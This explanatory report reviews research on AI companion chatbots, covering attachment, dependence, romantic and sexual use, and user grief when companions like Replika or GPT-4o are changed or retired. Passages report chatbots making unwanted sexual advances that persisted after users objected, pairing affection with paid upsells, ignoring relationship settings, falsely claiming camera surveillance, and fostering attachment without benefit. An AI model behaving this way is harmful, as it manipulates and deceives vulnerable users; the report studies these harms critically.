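|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful the chatbot was | +0.2 (not statistically significant) |
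| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot and connected to it | +10.34 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 |
| Belief that AI is conscious and has feelings | +4.93 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not statistically significant) |

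The advantage shrank because engagement with relationship-seeking chatbots fell by about 0.17 points per session, while engagement with the distant ones rose by 0.19 as people warmed to them. Companies that train chatbots on people's reactions to single conversations would see the 11-point advantage but miss its decline.

By contrast, separation distress, the sadness at finishing each week's conversations, rose by about two points a week on average across all the settings, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking AI. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot. Some may have been sorry that a paid study was ending, since 93% said they had enjoyed it. But that would not explain why people with relationship-seeking chatbots were sadder than the others, because the study ended the same way for everyone.

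As the weeks passed, people grew more attached to the AI but felt less understood. The feeling of being understood also declined faster with relationship-seeking AI.

Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot. Doing so took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials, so other differences between the groups might explain this.

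The goodbye test gave weaker evidence about relationship-seeking than the questionnaires did. Moderately relationship-seeking chatbots received the most goodbyes, but the coldest ones also received many. The overall difference between positive and negative settings was not statistically significant. Perhaps some people said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

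Personal conversations increased reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. On a measure that covered acting on the chatbot's advice and wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions, people assigned to personal topics scored 8.6 points higher than those assigned to politics. A relationship-seeking manner added only 2.7 points. The gap between topics grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. This suggests that people can come to rely on a fairly plain assistant if they regularly take personal problems to it.

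Giving a chatbot memory had little effect on attachment, although participants clearly noticed whether their chatbot had it. They thought relationship-seeking chatbots remembered more, even when those chatbots had no memory.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked when the chatbot's relationship-seeking was set to 0.5, and people liked it less at full strength. The typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 on the same scale. Raising the setting by 1 added about 2.4 points to a model's relationship-seeking score, so moving from 0.28 to 0.5 would add about half a point. Scores were rising by almost one point a year, so typical models would reach 0.5 during 2026 if that trend continued.

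None of this improved people's wellbeing. Relationship-seeking AI slightly lifted their mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. People assigned to personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal-topics group was no worse off than people who had only one session, while the politics group was slightly better off. The researchers suggest that talking about feelings may have replaced something more useful rather than done direct harm, but this again depends on comparing groups that they did not form at random.

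### Wanting it more while liking it less

Individual experiences can differ widely from the average, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

The researchers consider the last row a signal that dependence is forming. To show how much the chatbot's behaviour contributed, they used a measure from medicine called the number needed to harm:

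number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people exposed to relationship-seeking AI rather than relationship-avoiding AI, one extra person showed this pattern, or about 43 per 1,000. When people who had personal conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot were compared with people who discussed politics with a distant one, there was one extra person for every 11, or about 91 per 1,000.

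The study's other statistics imply that about 25% of people with relationship-seeking chatbots came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, compared with 21% of those with distant ones. In the stronger comparison, the figures are about 27% and, among people discussing politics with a cold chatbot, 18%. Since many people with distant chatbots also showed this pattern, it would be a mistake to conclude that companionship made 23% of people dependent.

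The pattern is not a diagnosis. People fit it if their "wanting" rose and their enjoyment fell over time, however slightly. A single question about sadness measured wanting, and nobody had to lose sleep, skip work or fail to stop to be counted. Because wanting rose on average at every setting, many people needed only a slight drop in enjoyment to fit the pattern.

The statistical test was also one-sided, so it tested only for an increase in risk. For relationship-seeking alone, the p-value was 0.025, or about 0.05 in an ordinary two-sided test, so the evidence is borderline. The evidence is stronger for relationship-seeking combined with personal conversations, with a p-value of 0.002. The trial compared different kinds of chatbot, so neither result shows the risk of using a companion compared with using no AI.

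Even with these limits, this is the best evidence that a chatbot's manner can increase attachment without making people feel better. It does not show what happens after a year. Participants who were sadder about the conversations ending were also more interested in seeking AI companionship later, which suggests that use could create demand for more use. But this finding is a correlation, and the researchers did not track whether participants later sought AI companionship.

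### Signs of dependence in ordinary use

Nguyen and colleagues studied whether emotional dependence and harm go together in real companion conversations. They listed 14 behaviours related to emotional dependence and, separately, 35 harms. Three to five people then labelled each of 114 transcripts from Replika and Character.AI users, and a label counted only if a majority agreed on it.

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, and at least one visible harm appeared in 10.5%. The most common behaviours were mild. Users treated the AI as a genuine companion in 58 transcripts, for example by asking about its "life as a spy", and shared details of their private lives in 35. The label "emotional dependence" appeared in only 16, and it covered seeking comfort from the AI, which the researchers themselves define as reliance rather than dependence.

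Stronger signs were much rarer. Five transcripts, or about 4%, included claims that the AI met needs nobody else could, and the same number included users saying they had no need to talk to other people. Only one showed a user compulsively returning to the chatbot. Messages showing any of the behaviours were concentrated among a few people, with five transcripts containing 61% of them.

The 10.5% is also hard to interpret. Replika clearly made things worse for one man, who told it that his wife had cheated on him and felt ignored when it replied by asking his name. But the researchers also counted a user who said that talking to the companion had made them realise how lonely they were, which might have been useful to learn. "Dependency" was also on both the list of harms and the list of behaviours, so some of the overlap between the two comes from the definitions.

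Transcripts can also miss harm, since someone who stops seeing friends may never mention it to the chatbot. Half of the 63 users whose messages had usable dates had histories covering no more than a few hours, which is too short to show whether someone keeps trying and failing to stop.

Rates are much lower for general-purpose assistants. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used a language model to check more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection or dependence, so that no person had to read the messages. OpenAI describes emotional engagement with ChatGPT as rare in its summary of this research.

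Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice feature. Even among these users, most triggered any given check for emotional signs rarely or never, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over about three months, most of the users the team could track showed the signs about as often as before or less often. A small group showed them increasingly often, but the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else in their lives was responsible.

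People who already want emotional conversations may also choose the features that suit them. In ordinary use, most signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text chats. But in the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, which assigned voice at random, voice users did not clearly show more of these signs.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in October 2025, about 0.15% of all ChatGPT users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. OpenAI looked for exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is close to emotional dependence. ChatGPT had already passed 400 million weekly users that February, so 0.15% is at least 600,000 people.

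Studies of people who write about their companions online are at the other extreme. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. They sorted the descriptions by the role the companion played and looked for signs of behavioural addiction. When the companion was a romantic partner, 38% of interactions involved using it to change one's mood and 15% involved strong attachment. Disruption to daily life was most common when the companion acted as a coach (25%).

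The result for coaches is surprising, since an AI lover seems more likely to disrupt a user's life than an AI mentor. Perhaps people who ask a coach for help are more likely to describe trouble with work or relationships in the same post, whether or not the AI caused it. The model inferred the signs from what users wrote and agreed with human readers about 80% of the time, so the percentages are better for comparing roles than for estimating how many users have a problem.

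### Why the figures differ so much

| Source | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Companion transcripts with any of 14 behaviours | 63.2% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Reddit accounts of AI romantic partners that involved changing one's mood | 38% |
| Kirk and colleagues | Trial participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less | 23.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Companion transcripts with visible harm | 10.5% |
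| Nguyen and colleagues | Users' messages with any of the 14 behaviours | 9.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Companion transcripts with claims that the AI was uniquely able to meet the user's needs | 4% |
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users with possible heightened attachment | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT messages with possible heightened attachment | 0.03% |

Much of the difference comes from who was sampled. Everyone who donated a transcript used a companion app, while most ChatGPT users want help with writing, work or homework. Gottfried and colleagues found that about 8% of American chatbot users had used one for companionship. If 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users had also done so, and everyone OpenAI flagged was among them, the flagged 0.15% of all weekly users would be about 2% of those who had used it for companionship.

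That is not far from the 4% of transcripts with claims of exclusivity. This rough calculation mixes American adults with users around the world, but it suggests that the figures conflict less than they seem to. Among people who use AI as a companion, researchers find stronger signs of dependence in a few per cent. The higher figures mostly describe reliance, affection or ordinary confiding.

OpenAI's figure of 0.15% covers only users who showed signs of dependence in one particular week. It leaves out someone who depended heavily on ChatGPT in March but had stopped by October, so the share of users affected at some point in a year must be higher, unless the same people show signs every week.

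Small errors also have a large effect on estimates of something rare. Suppose that 150 of 100,000 users are truly dependent, and that an automated check finds 80% of them, or 120 people. If it also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other users, it adds about 100 people. The estimated rate would then be 0.22% instead of 0.15%, and almost half the people flagged would not be dependent. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and warns that its estimates may change considerably as its methods improve. Outside researchers cannot check these estimates because OpenAI holds the conversations.

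### Is it an addiction?

Many heavy users call themselves addicted, and some researchers agree. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 334 Reddit posts and comments about compulsive chatbot use with six components of behavioural addiction described by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. The examples in this table are invented.

| Component | Meaning | How it might look with a companion |
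|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts | Planning the evening's conversation during meetings |
| Mood modification | The person uses it to change how they feel | Opening the app after every argument |
| Tolerance | They need more of it for the same effect | Twenty minutes used to be enough, and now two hours are not |
| Withdrawal | They feel bad when they cut down | Becoming irritable on a weekend without the app |
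| Conflict | It interferes with the rest of life | Missing work after talking until four in the morning |
| Relapse | They try to stop and cannot | Deleting the app and reinstalling it the next day |

Shen and colleagues found symptoms that matched this account, including conflict and relapse. They attribute the appeal to an "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. They also describe three types of addiction: absorption in roleplay, attachment to a companion, and compulsive information seeking. The type could matter for treatment, because replacing the chatbot with another activity seemed to help people absorbed in roleplay more than it helped others.

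A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) compares free chatbots to a drug dealer's free samples and points out that many people use drugs without becoming addicted while others have their lives destroyed. The comparison illustrates how a low average risk can hide severe harm to a few people, but it is not evidence that chatbots act like drugs.

*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) makes the main case against the word "addiction". The paper reviews research on supposed ChatGPT addiction and finds too little evidence that it harmed people or stopped them from functioning in daily life. The Reddit accounts partly answer this objection because they describe real disruption. However, Shen and colleagues found those accounts by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so the sample can't be used to estimate how common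 these experiences are.

Questionnaires can also exaggerate the problem. Someone who thinks about a companion all day and talks to it to cheer up has two of Griffiths' six components, but so does someone who has just fallen in love or taken up the guitar. Maurage and Billieux (2026), in *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior*, found this weakness in scales for social media. Some questions measured a core of problematic use, which had a weak link to poor sleep and psychological problems, while others measured involvement that had little or no link to them. Adding up all the answers can therefore make enthusiastic users seem addicted.

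The Reddit study of companion roles has the same problem. In one post that Agarwal and colleagues use as an example, a user sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and ended up "blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work". The researchers counted this as two signs of addiction. They also replaced tolerance with "attachment to chatbot", so attachment alone could count as a sign.

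Psychiatry has a stricter standard for video games, the closest established comparison. The World Health Organization defines gaming disorder as losing control over playing, putting it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continuing despite negative consequences, typically for a year. The student in Chen and Hiniker's interviews who skipped classes to talk to her companion put it ahead of other activities. To decide whether she met the whole definition, a clinician would also need to know whether she had tried to stop and how long the problem had lasted.

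The British trial only partly supports a comparison with drugs. Wanting and liking separated for some people, as they can in addiction. But larger doses of a drug usually produce more dependence, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that the most relationship-seeking chatbot put people off. They also found no overall damage to wellbeing, and think it more likely that heavy use crowds out sleep, exercise or time with friends. Their participants were members of the general public talking for a few minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who already spends whole nights with a companion.

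"Addiction" therefore reasonably describes some cases, especially when people have repeatedly failed to stop and their work or relationships have suffered. The evidence does not support applying the term to everyone who is attached to a companion or uses one daily. To find out how many people have a disorder, researchers would need to follow a representative group of users for at least a year, with clinicians interviewing them about control, daily functioning and attempts to quit.

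## What is different about romantic and sexual chat?

Romantic and sexual chat carries risks that friendly chat mostly does not. A chatbot may make unwanted sexual advances, a user's human partner may feel betrayed, and a company may hold a record of the user's fantasies. Users also report benefits, such as confidence and comfort during illness, but researchers have hardly tested those claims.

### Who starts a romance, and how

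Much of what researchers know comes from small groups of volunteers and from online forums. In 2026, Chen and Hiniker interviewed their 16 young adults for about an hour each, and 12 of them shared screenshots of important moments in their AI relationships. Many had started these relationships when they were lonely, at odds with their family or unhappy with a human partner. One man thought he was too ugly for anyone to want him. Others wanted relief from exam stress or a chance to explore a fantasy. For example, a woman who dates only women had chosen only male companions.

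In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify 1,506 of the most popular posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. About 250 posts explained how the relationship began, and roughly 60% of those described it starting by accident, often while the person was using the AI for a practical task. Members mentioned ChatGPT far more often than Replika, but Replika users have their own forum. The percentages are rough because a second language model agreed only moderately with the first one's classifications.

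In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) searched more widely and found 3,292 posts in 24 Reddit communities whose writers disclosed a romance with an AI. Only 6% of the posts were mainly about love and affection, while 31% were about technical problems and 26% about the platforms' rules. The 6% figure understates how much affection the posts contain, because the researchers gave each post only one topic. For example, one user called a Replika companion "my wife" and wrote that "she has my heart", but the post counted as technical because it asked for ways to make her more lifelike.

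Reddit research leaves out most of the world. *'My Dataset of Love'* (Wang, Pang and Hui, 2025) draws on 1,766 posts and 60,925 comments from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, and on interviews with 23 people, 12 of whom had experience of AI romance.

| Source | Whom the sample covers | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Hiniker | 16 people aged 18 to 26 with a current or past AI partner | Older users and anyone unwilling to discuss the romance |
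| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Writers of one forum's most popular posts | People who never post, and those who left unhappy |
| Chang and colleagues | English-speaking Reddit users, mostly in Replika and Character.AI communities | Most people whose partner is a general-purpose assistant |
| Wang and colleagues | Users of a Chinese platform whose members are nearly 70% women | People outside China, and many men |

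### How much of it is about sex?

People who post about AI partners write much more about romance than about sex. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that romantic companionship was the main need in 23.3% of posts in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and sexual connection in 3.2%. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used language models to sort 5,504 posts from eight companion communities. Among the 970 posts that focused on a relationship, romance and companionship each accounted for about 46% and sexual content for 8%.

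Those figures cover public discussion, which may differ from what people do in private. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also cite an analysis of one million ChatGPT conversations in which sexual roleplay was the second most common use. These users were not writing for an audience, though they may not be typical either.

For *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, and asked about sexual and romantic use separately.

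| Activity with an AI | Share who did it often |
|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI that acted as a committed romantic partner | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual roleplay | 13% |
| Generating sexually explicit content | 11% |
| Solo sexual activity while chatting | 8% |

The 15% figure looks high next to the Pew Research Center's finding that 7% of Americans under 30 use chatbots for companionship. One reason may be that some people don't think of erotic chat as companionship. The survey that found 15% also used an online panel, and even a few careless answers can inflate the figures for an uncommon activity. Willoughby and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 had used an AI as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month.

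### How romances deepen and end

The relationships in Chen and Hiniker's study grew much as human ones do. One woman went from chatting two hours a day to chatting all day. Another told her companion that she was pregnant, and they acted out antenatal appointments and shopping for baby clothes. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, some members hold weddings and wear rings.

Thirteen of the 16 had quarrelled with their companion, and seven had broken up with it. Some no longer needed it. One woman had turned to a chatbot after breaking up with a human partner and deleted the app about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends. Others lost interest because the conversations became repetitive or the companion kept forgetting what they had said.

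Five of the seven went back. One man returned after about a year because he was lonely. Going back to an AI companion is easier than going back to a person because the companion is still available, while a person may hold a grudge or have met someone else.

### What users say they gain

Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought that an AI romance had prepared them for human ones. One woman called it "a trial run". Her companion kept telling her that she was funny and should talk to people, and she made friends at college whom she might otherwise have been too shy to approach. Another learned to tell a boyfriend when she was upset, before she exploded.

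Some people are drawn to AI partners because they feel safe with them. A forum member quoted by Pataranutaporn and colleagues wrote of an AI partner, "He will never abuse me, cheat on me, or take my money". A man whose former girlfriend had not liked him talking to anyone was confused at first when his AI companion encouraged him to live his own life. Other users value exploring sex without judgement. One woman on the forum said she had explored things with her AI that she had never dared to try with her husband, and that her husband welcomed the change in her.

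People with health conditions describe more practical help. One autistic man in Chen and Hiniker's study used the companion app Kindroid during meltdowns between therapy sessions and could usually rejoin his family after about 20 minutes. A woman with depression and anxiety took her medication more reliably because her companion nudged her. But another man stopped both medication and therapy after his companion helped him manage stress. He said his anxiety had improved. Chen and Hiniker warn that patients should usually make such decisions with their therapist.

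These accounts are good evidence of what people value, but they can't show that the companion caused the improvement. The woman who made friends at college had also just arrived somewhere full of new people. Another participant said she had become more patient with other people's anger, but that after months of constant validation she found it harder to comfort anyone else.

*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in AI romances, proposes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it, which may explain such mixed results. If so, a confident person might become more outgoing while a withdrawn one retreats further. The interviews also fit a simpler explanation, that people whose lives are improving anyway give their companion some of the credit.

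The longer randomised trials did not assign anyone to a romance. In the trial that came closest, three weeks of Replika made no significant difference to people's social health. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, and less interaction with other people partly explained the link. This counts against the idea that companions generally lead people back to human company. However, the finding is a correlation, it covers all kinds of companionship, not just romance, and almost two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey.

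### When the chatbot makes the advances

The best-documented risk of sexual chat is that some people get it without wanting it. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (*AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, 2025) collected 154,315 Google Play reviews of Replika from 2017 to 2023. Among the 35,105 negative reviews, they found 800 complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour. Because a chatbot has no desires, "harassment" here refers to the user's experience of unwelcome sexual behaviour that left them feeling offended, humiliated or intimidated.

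In 22% of the 800 complaints, the chatbot persisted after the user objected. In 13%, it sent unwanted pictures or asked for them, and in 12% the advance led to an offer of a paid subscription. By the seventh message, one user had received a prompt to view blurred lingerie pictures, in which the AI said it had "missed" the user.

Users could try to control the chatbot by voting down a reply, telling it to stop or choosing a type of relationship, but 11% of the complaints described these controls failing. One person chose the "brother" setting to prevent flirting, and Replika flirted anyway. Even some people who had paid for the romantic setting said the chatbot was far more sexual than they wanted.

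These complaints never exceeded about 3% of a month's reviews. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) gives a much higher figure, 16.3%, but that is the share of harmful Replika behaviours that involved sexual misconduct, not the share of users who experienced it. Neither figure measures how common such experiences are, because reviews come only from users who choose to write them. Namvarpour and colleagues also manually checked only the reviews that a language model had flagged.

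The problem may have become less common. Complaints fell sharply after Replika restricted erotic roleplay in early 2023. In the Reddit posts that Chang and colleagues studied, the share about risky or unwanted chatbot behaviour also declined over the years, although that category includes incoherent replies as well as sexual ones. Chatbots may have improved, or users may have posted more about rules and filters.

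Personas can also cause trouble. One Reddit user created a character that became sexually coercive and would not let the user's own character leave the house. The user wondered whether the word "possessive" in its description was the cause. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study was similarly surprised by a character that a stranger had based on a book she didn't know.

### Consent in one direction

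Companions rarely refuse a user for long. One man told Chen and Hiniker that he would announce an intimate conversation and "then it agreed". When a chatbot does say no, persistence often works. A woman using DeepSeek, a Chinese general-purpose assistant, confessed her love to her companion, which told her to love someone in the real world. She kept asking for three or four days and told it that its refusals hurt her, and it eventually said yes. A member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI proposed marriage to a companion that turned him down. He said he would never give up, "and she relented".

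Treating a refusal as the start of a negotiation is a dangerous habit between people, and users who practise it every day with an AI may carry it over to human partners. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants came close to describing this when he said his companion had made him want a partner who was "a little more obedient", though he knew this was unrealistic.

But nobody has followed users to see whether they treat human refusals differently. Some users also apply ordinary standards of consent to their companions. Another forum member loved an AI but wrote, "I also don't want to force it." A woman in the interview study decided, after having a possessive AI boyfriend, that she should avoid possessive men.

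### Human partners and the wish to date

Some people have both an AI partner and a human one. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe 72% of users on the forum as single, but that figure includes everyone who did not mention a partner. The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* suggests that people in relationships may be at least as likely as single people to use romantic companions. *Secret Soulmates* surveyed only people with partners, so it cannot be used to compare the two groups.

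Many people who often chat with an AI partner hide it from their human partner. In the survey reported by Deseret News (2026), 15% of respondents were frequent users. Of these, 30% said their human partner knew nothing about it, and another quarter had told their partner only part of the truth. About half of the frequent users who were hiding something expected their partner to disapprove. Deseret News overstated the secrecy when it reported that one in seven young adults in relationships had a "secret and frequent romantic attachment" to a chatbot, because frequent users whose partner knew nothing made up only 4% to 5% of everyone surveyed.

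Couples disagree about what the behaviour means. About a third of Willoughby and colleagues' respondents considered it cheating, and four in ten did not. One woman on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI was torn between her boyfriend, who had grown uncomfortable with her AI companion, and the companion, which had helped her "through so much".

People who often both chatted and roleplayed with an AI partner had less stable relationships and communicated less well with their human partners. Willoughby and colleagues accept that they cannot tell which came first, since people in failing relationships may turn to an AI for comfort. The researchers also combined romantic and sexual roleplay in this comparison, so it cannot show whether sexual use is worse for couples than affectionate talk.

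Comparing a human partner with an AI may hurt the partner even if they don't know about the AI. *Secret Soulmates* reports in its main text that 60% of frequent users wished their partner behaved more like the AI, but its summary gives 50%. The publishers, the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies, promote marriage and family life. That is a reason to read their interpretation critically, but it does not make the users' answers false.

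In the interviews, such a comparison could affect someone's wish for a human partner. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim of that". Another thought she could accept a marriage without love because she had already had an ideal relationship with her AI. Others came to want a human partner who listened better. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, 3.1% of posts described better relationships with other people and 2.0% described damaged ones, but the forum exists to support AI relationships and probably attracts people with happier experiences.

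### Shame and intimate data

Many users hide the romance from everyone, not only from a partner. One man told Chen and Hiniker that the worst part was having nobody to tell, because people "will say that you are crazy". Another, who lied to artist friends who opposed AI, said he hated "living a lie". Secrecy can also keep friends from noticing if the relationship starts to do harm. Some users are open, though: Wang and colleagues describe a Chinese influencer with more than 933,000 followers who introduced her ChatGPT boyfriend to her mother, and the mother praised him for looking after her daughter.

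A leak of chat records is more serious when users are ashamed of what they wrote. Someone who has hidden a sexual interest from their family has more to lose than someone who asked a chatbot for recipes. Users in Chang and colleagues' sample asked what companies kept after they deleted an account and whether a breach could link their chats to their email address. They asked mostly as a precaution, not because they knew of a leak.

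Chatbots can also invent threats to privacy. Some Replika users said their companion claimed to watch or record them through their camera. Namvarpour and colleagues think the chatbot probably made this up. Other users hardly worry about privacy, which came up in only 0.9% of the posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. These studies measure how much people worry about privacy and don't show how often companies expose users' secrets.

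### Is simulated desire wrong?

The case for letting adults use these products rests on freedom and privacy. A retired man on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI said he is "a full grown man" who can do as he pleases. If he knows that his partner is an AI, enjoys the conversation and harms nobody, others need a strong reason to stop him. Pataranutaporn and colleagues recommend rules against manipulative behaviour rather than broad restrictions, which could take away something that helps people.

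Critics argue that the relationship is deceptive even when users know they are talking to an AI. Willoughby and colleagues call it "counterfeit" because a companion cannot make sacrifices or grow with someone, and because the product steers users towards what makes the company money. On this view, a user who feels desired has been misled about what matters most to them.

Defenders can reply that people often enjoy simulated feeling. A theater audience isn't cheated when an actor kisses a woman he doesn't love. One woman told Wang and colleagues that she considered her AI partner her soulmate "compared to my husband". She may be wrong about what the AI feels, but she is the best judge of which conversations comfort her.

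The comparison with theatre fails when a chatbot expresses desire for a user in order to sell something. An actor playing a love scene does not tell someone in the audience that he misses her and then charge her extra for the next scene, but some Replika users had an experience much like that. People who defend adults' freedom to have erotic chats can still accept a ban on such sales tactics, so this objection supports rules about how companies behave more than a ban on the product.

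Critics also object that the chat degrades people even if it deceives nobody. Chang and colleagues cite warnings that companions can reinforce misogynistic myths and that some users use violence in roleplay to force an AI partner to submit. A man who spends every evening with an imaginary woman who exists to please him may come to respect real women less. Defenders reply that the same argument would apply to violent novels, that many users are women, and that no study has shown such attitudes spreading from chatbots to people. Critics can answer that readers cannot give orders to a novel's characters, and that nobody has run a study that could detect such an effect.

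Part of this dispute is factual, and studies that follow users and their human partners over several years could help resolve it. The rest is about whether it is bad to enjoy being treated as desirable by a chatbot that feels no desire, even if nobody is worse off. That question can't be settled with evidence about harm. Companies that allow erotic chat, as OpenAI has planned to do with an adult mode for ChatGPT, leave the judgement to each adult user.

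## What happens to users when a companion is changed or shut down?

Some users grieve when a company alters or closes their AI companion, and describe the loss in the words people use for a breakup or a death. Posts about mental health also become more common on forums, though nobody knows what share of users suffer serious harm. Companies could soften the loss with advance notice, chat exports or the option to return to the old version, but experimental evidence supports only the last.

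### Why an update can feel like a bereavement

The woman who set up Marco in the spring thinks of him as one continuing person, but to the company he is a product it can change overnight. If it replaces the language model behind him, Marco might keep his name, his portrait and his notes about her job interview, but stop teasing her and answer her good-morning message with a list of tips.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) calls this identity discontinuity, the sense that a companion is no longer the same individual. The paper draws on research into how people judge whether someone is still the same person. Changes in morality or personality disturb people more than changes in memory, and relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases react in a similar way. That may be why Marco's intact notes would be little comfort.

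A change to a companion also leaves users unsure whether it is gone. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied posts in five Reddit communities about the end of companion relationships. It compares the experience to "ambiguous loss", grief without a clean ending, because a companion that seems dead may still reply. Users who thought the change was reversible got stuck repeatedly trying to fix it. Those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, though they may already have been readier to let go.

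### Replika and Soulmate

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that used to flirt with users now replied "let's change the subject". According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, users described them as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". Others wrote about heartbreak and sexual rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

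On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to their original companions, with erotic roleplay restored. According to De Freitas and colleagues, users had not known why the change happened or how long it would last. The Italian order concerned Italians' data, so it does not explain why Luka gave no warning to users in other countries.

Soulmate's users had a little more time to say goodbye, because they realised the app was in trouble a few days before it closed in 2023, Scientific American reports. Some organised digital funerals. Mike, who was grieving for his companion Anne, told the researcher Jaime Banks that he hoped she could come back, but with the app shut down, he had no earlier version to return to.

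### GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that users campaigned for the old model under the hashtag #keep4o and called its successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote, "I cried all morning." Another user, quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), wrote to a companion called Hugh, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye."

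OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, then retired it in February 2026. By then r/MyBoyfriendIsAI had 48,000 members, according to The Guardian's *OpenAI retired its most seductive chatbot* (2026). Most defended GPT-4o and said that newer models lacked its emotion and understanding. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found that some users try to preserve their ChatGPT companions through updates by writing instructions for how the new model should behave, or by moving the companion to another company's AI.

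Many people who objected had reasons other than losing a companion. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that in one analysis of #keep4o posts, about 27% showed attachment to the model and 13% came from people who depended on it for work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted more than 57,000 posts by theme. One theme was how OpenAI handled the change, including how much notice it gave and how quickly it retired the model.

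### Withdrawals in 2026

In July 2026, China banned AI services "that lead to emotional dependence", in the words of Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent responded by pulling their companion apps (Stanciuc, *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, 2026). Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She told Fu (2026), in *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, that it was as if parents had forced the couple apart. She cried for days and never got to say goodbye. A rule against dependence can therefore distress users who are already attached, at least when companies comply by switching the service off.

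Character.AI gave its users more information when it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said the platform was still running but would close if no suitable buyer came forward. It linked to support resources and explained how to export data or delete an account. It also said it intended to warn subscribers before any change to paid features, but did not commit to a minimum notice period.

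*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the winning bidder as Smirks and Pangs, which plans to keep the platform running. Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will move to the new owner, but those of users under 18 will not. A US bankruptcy court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

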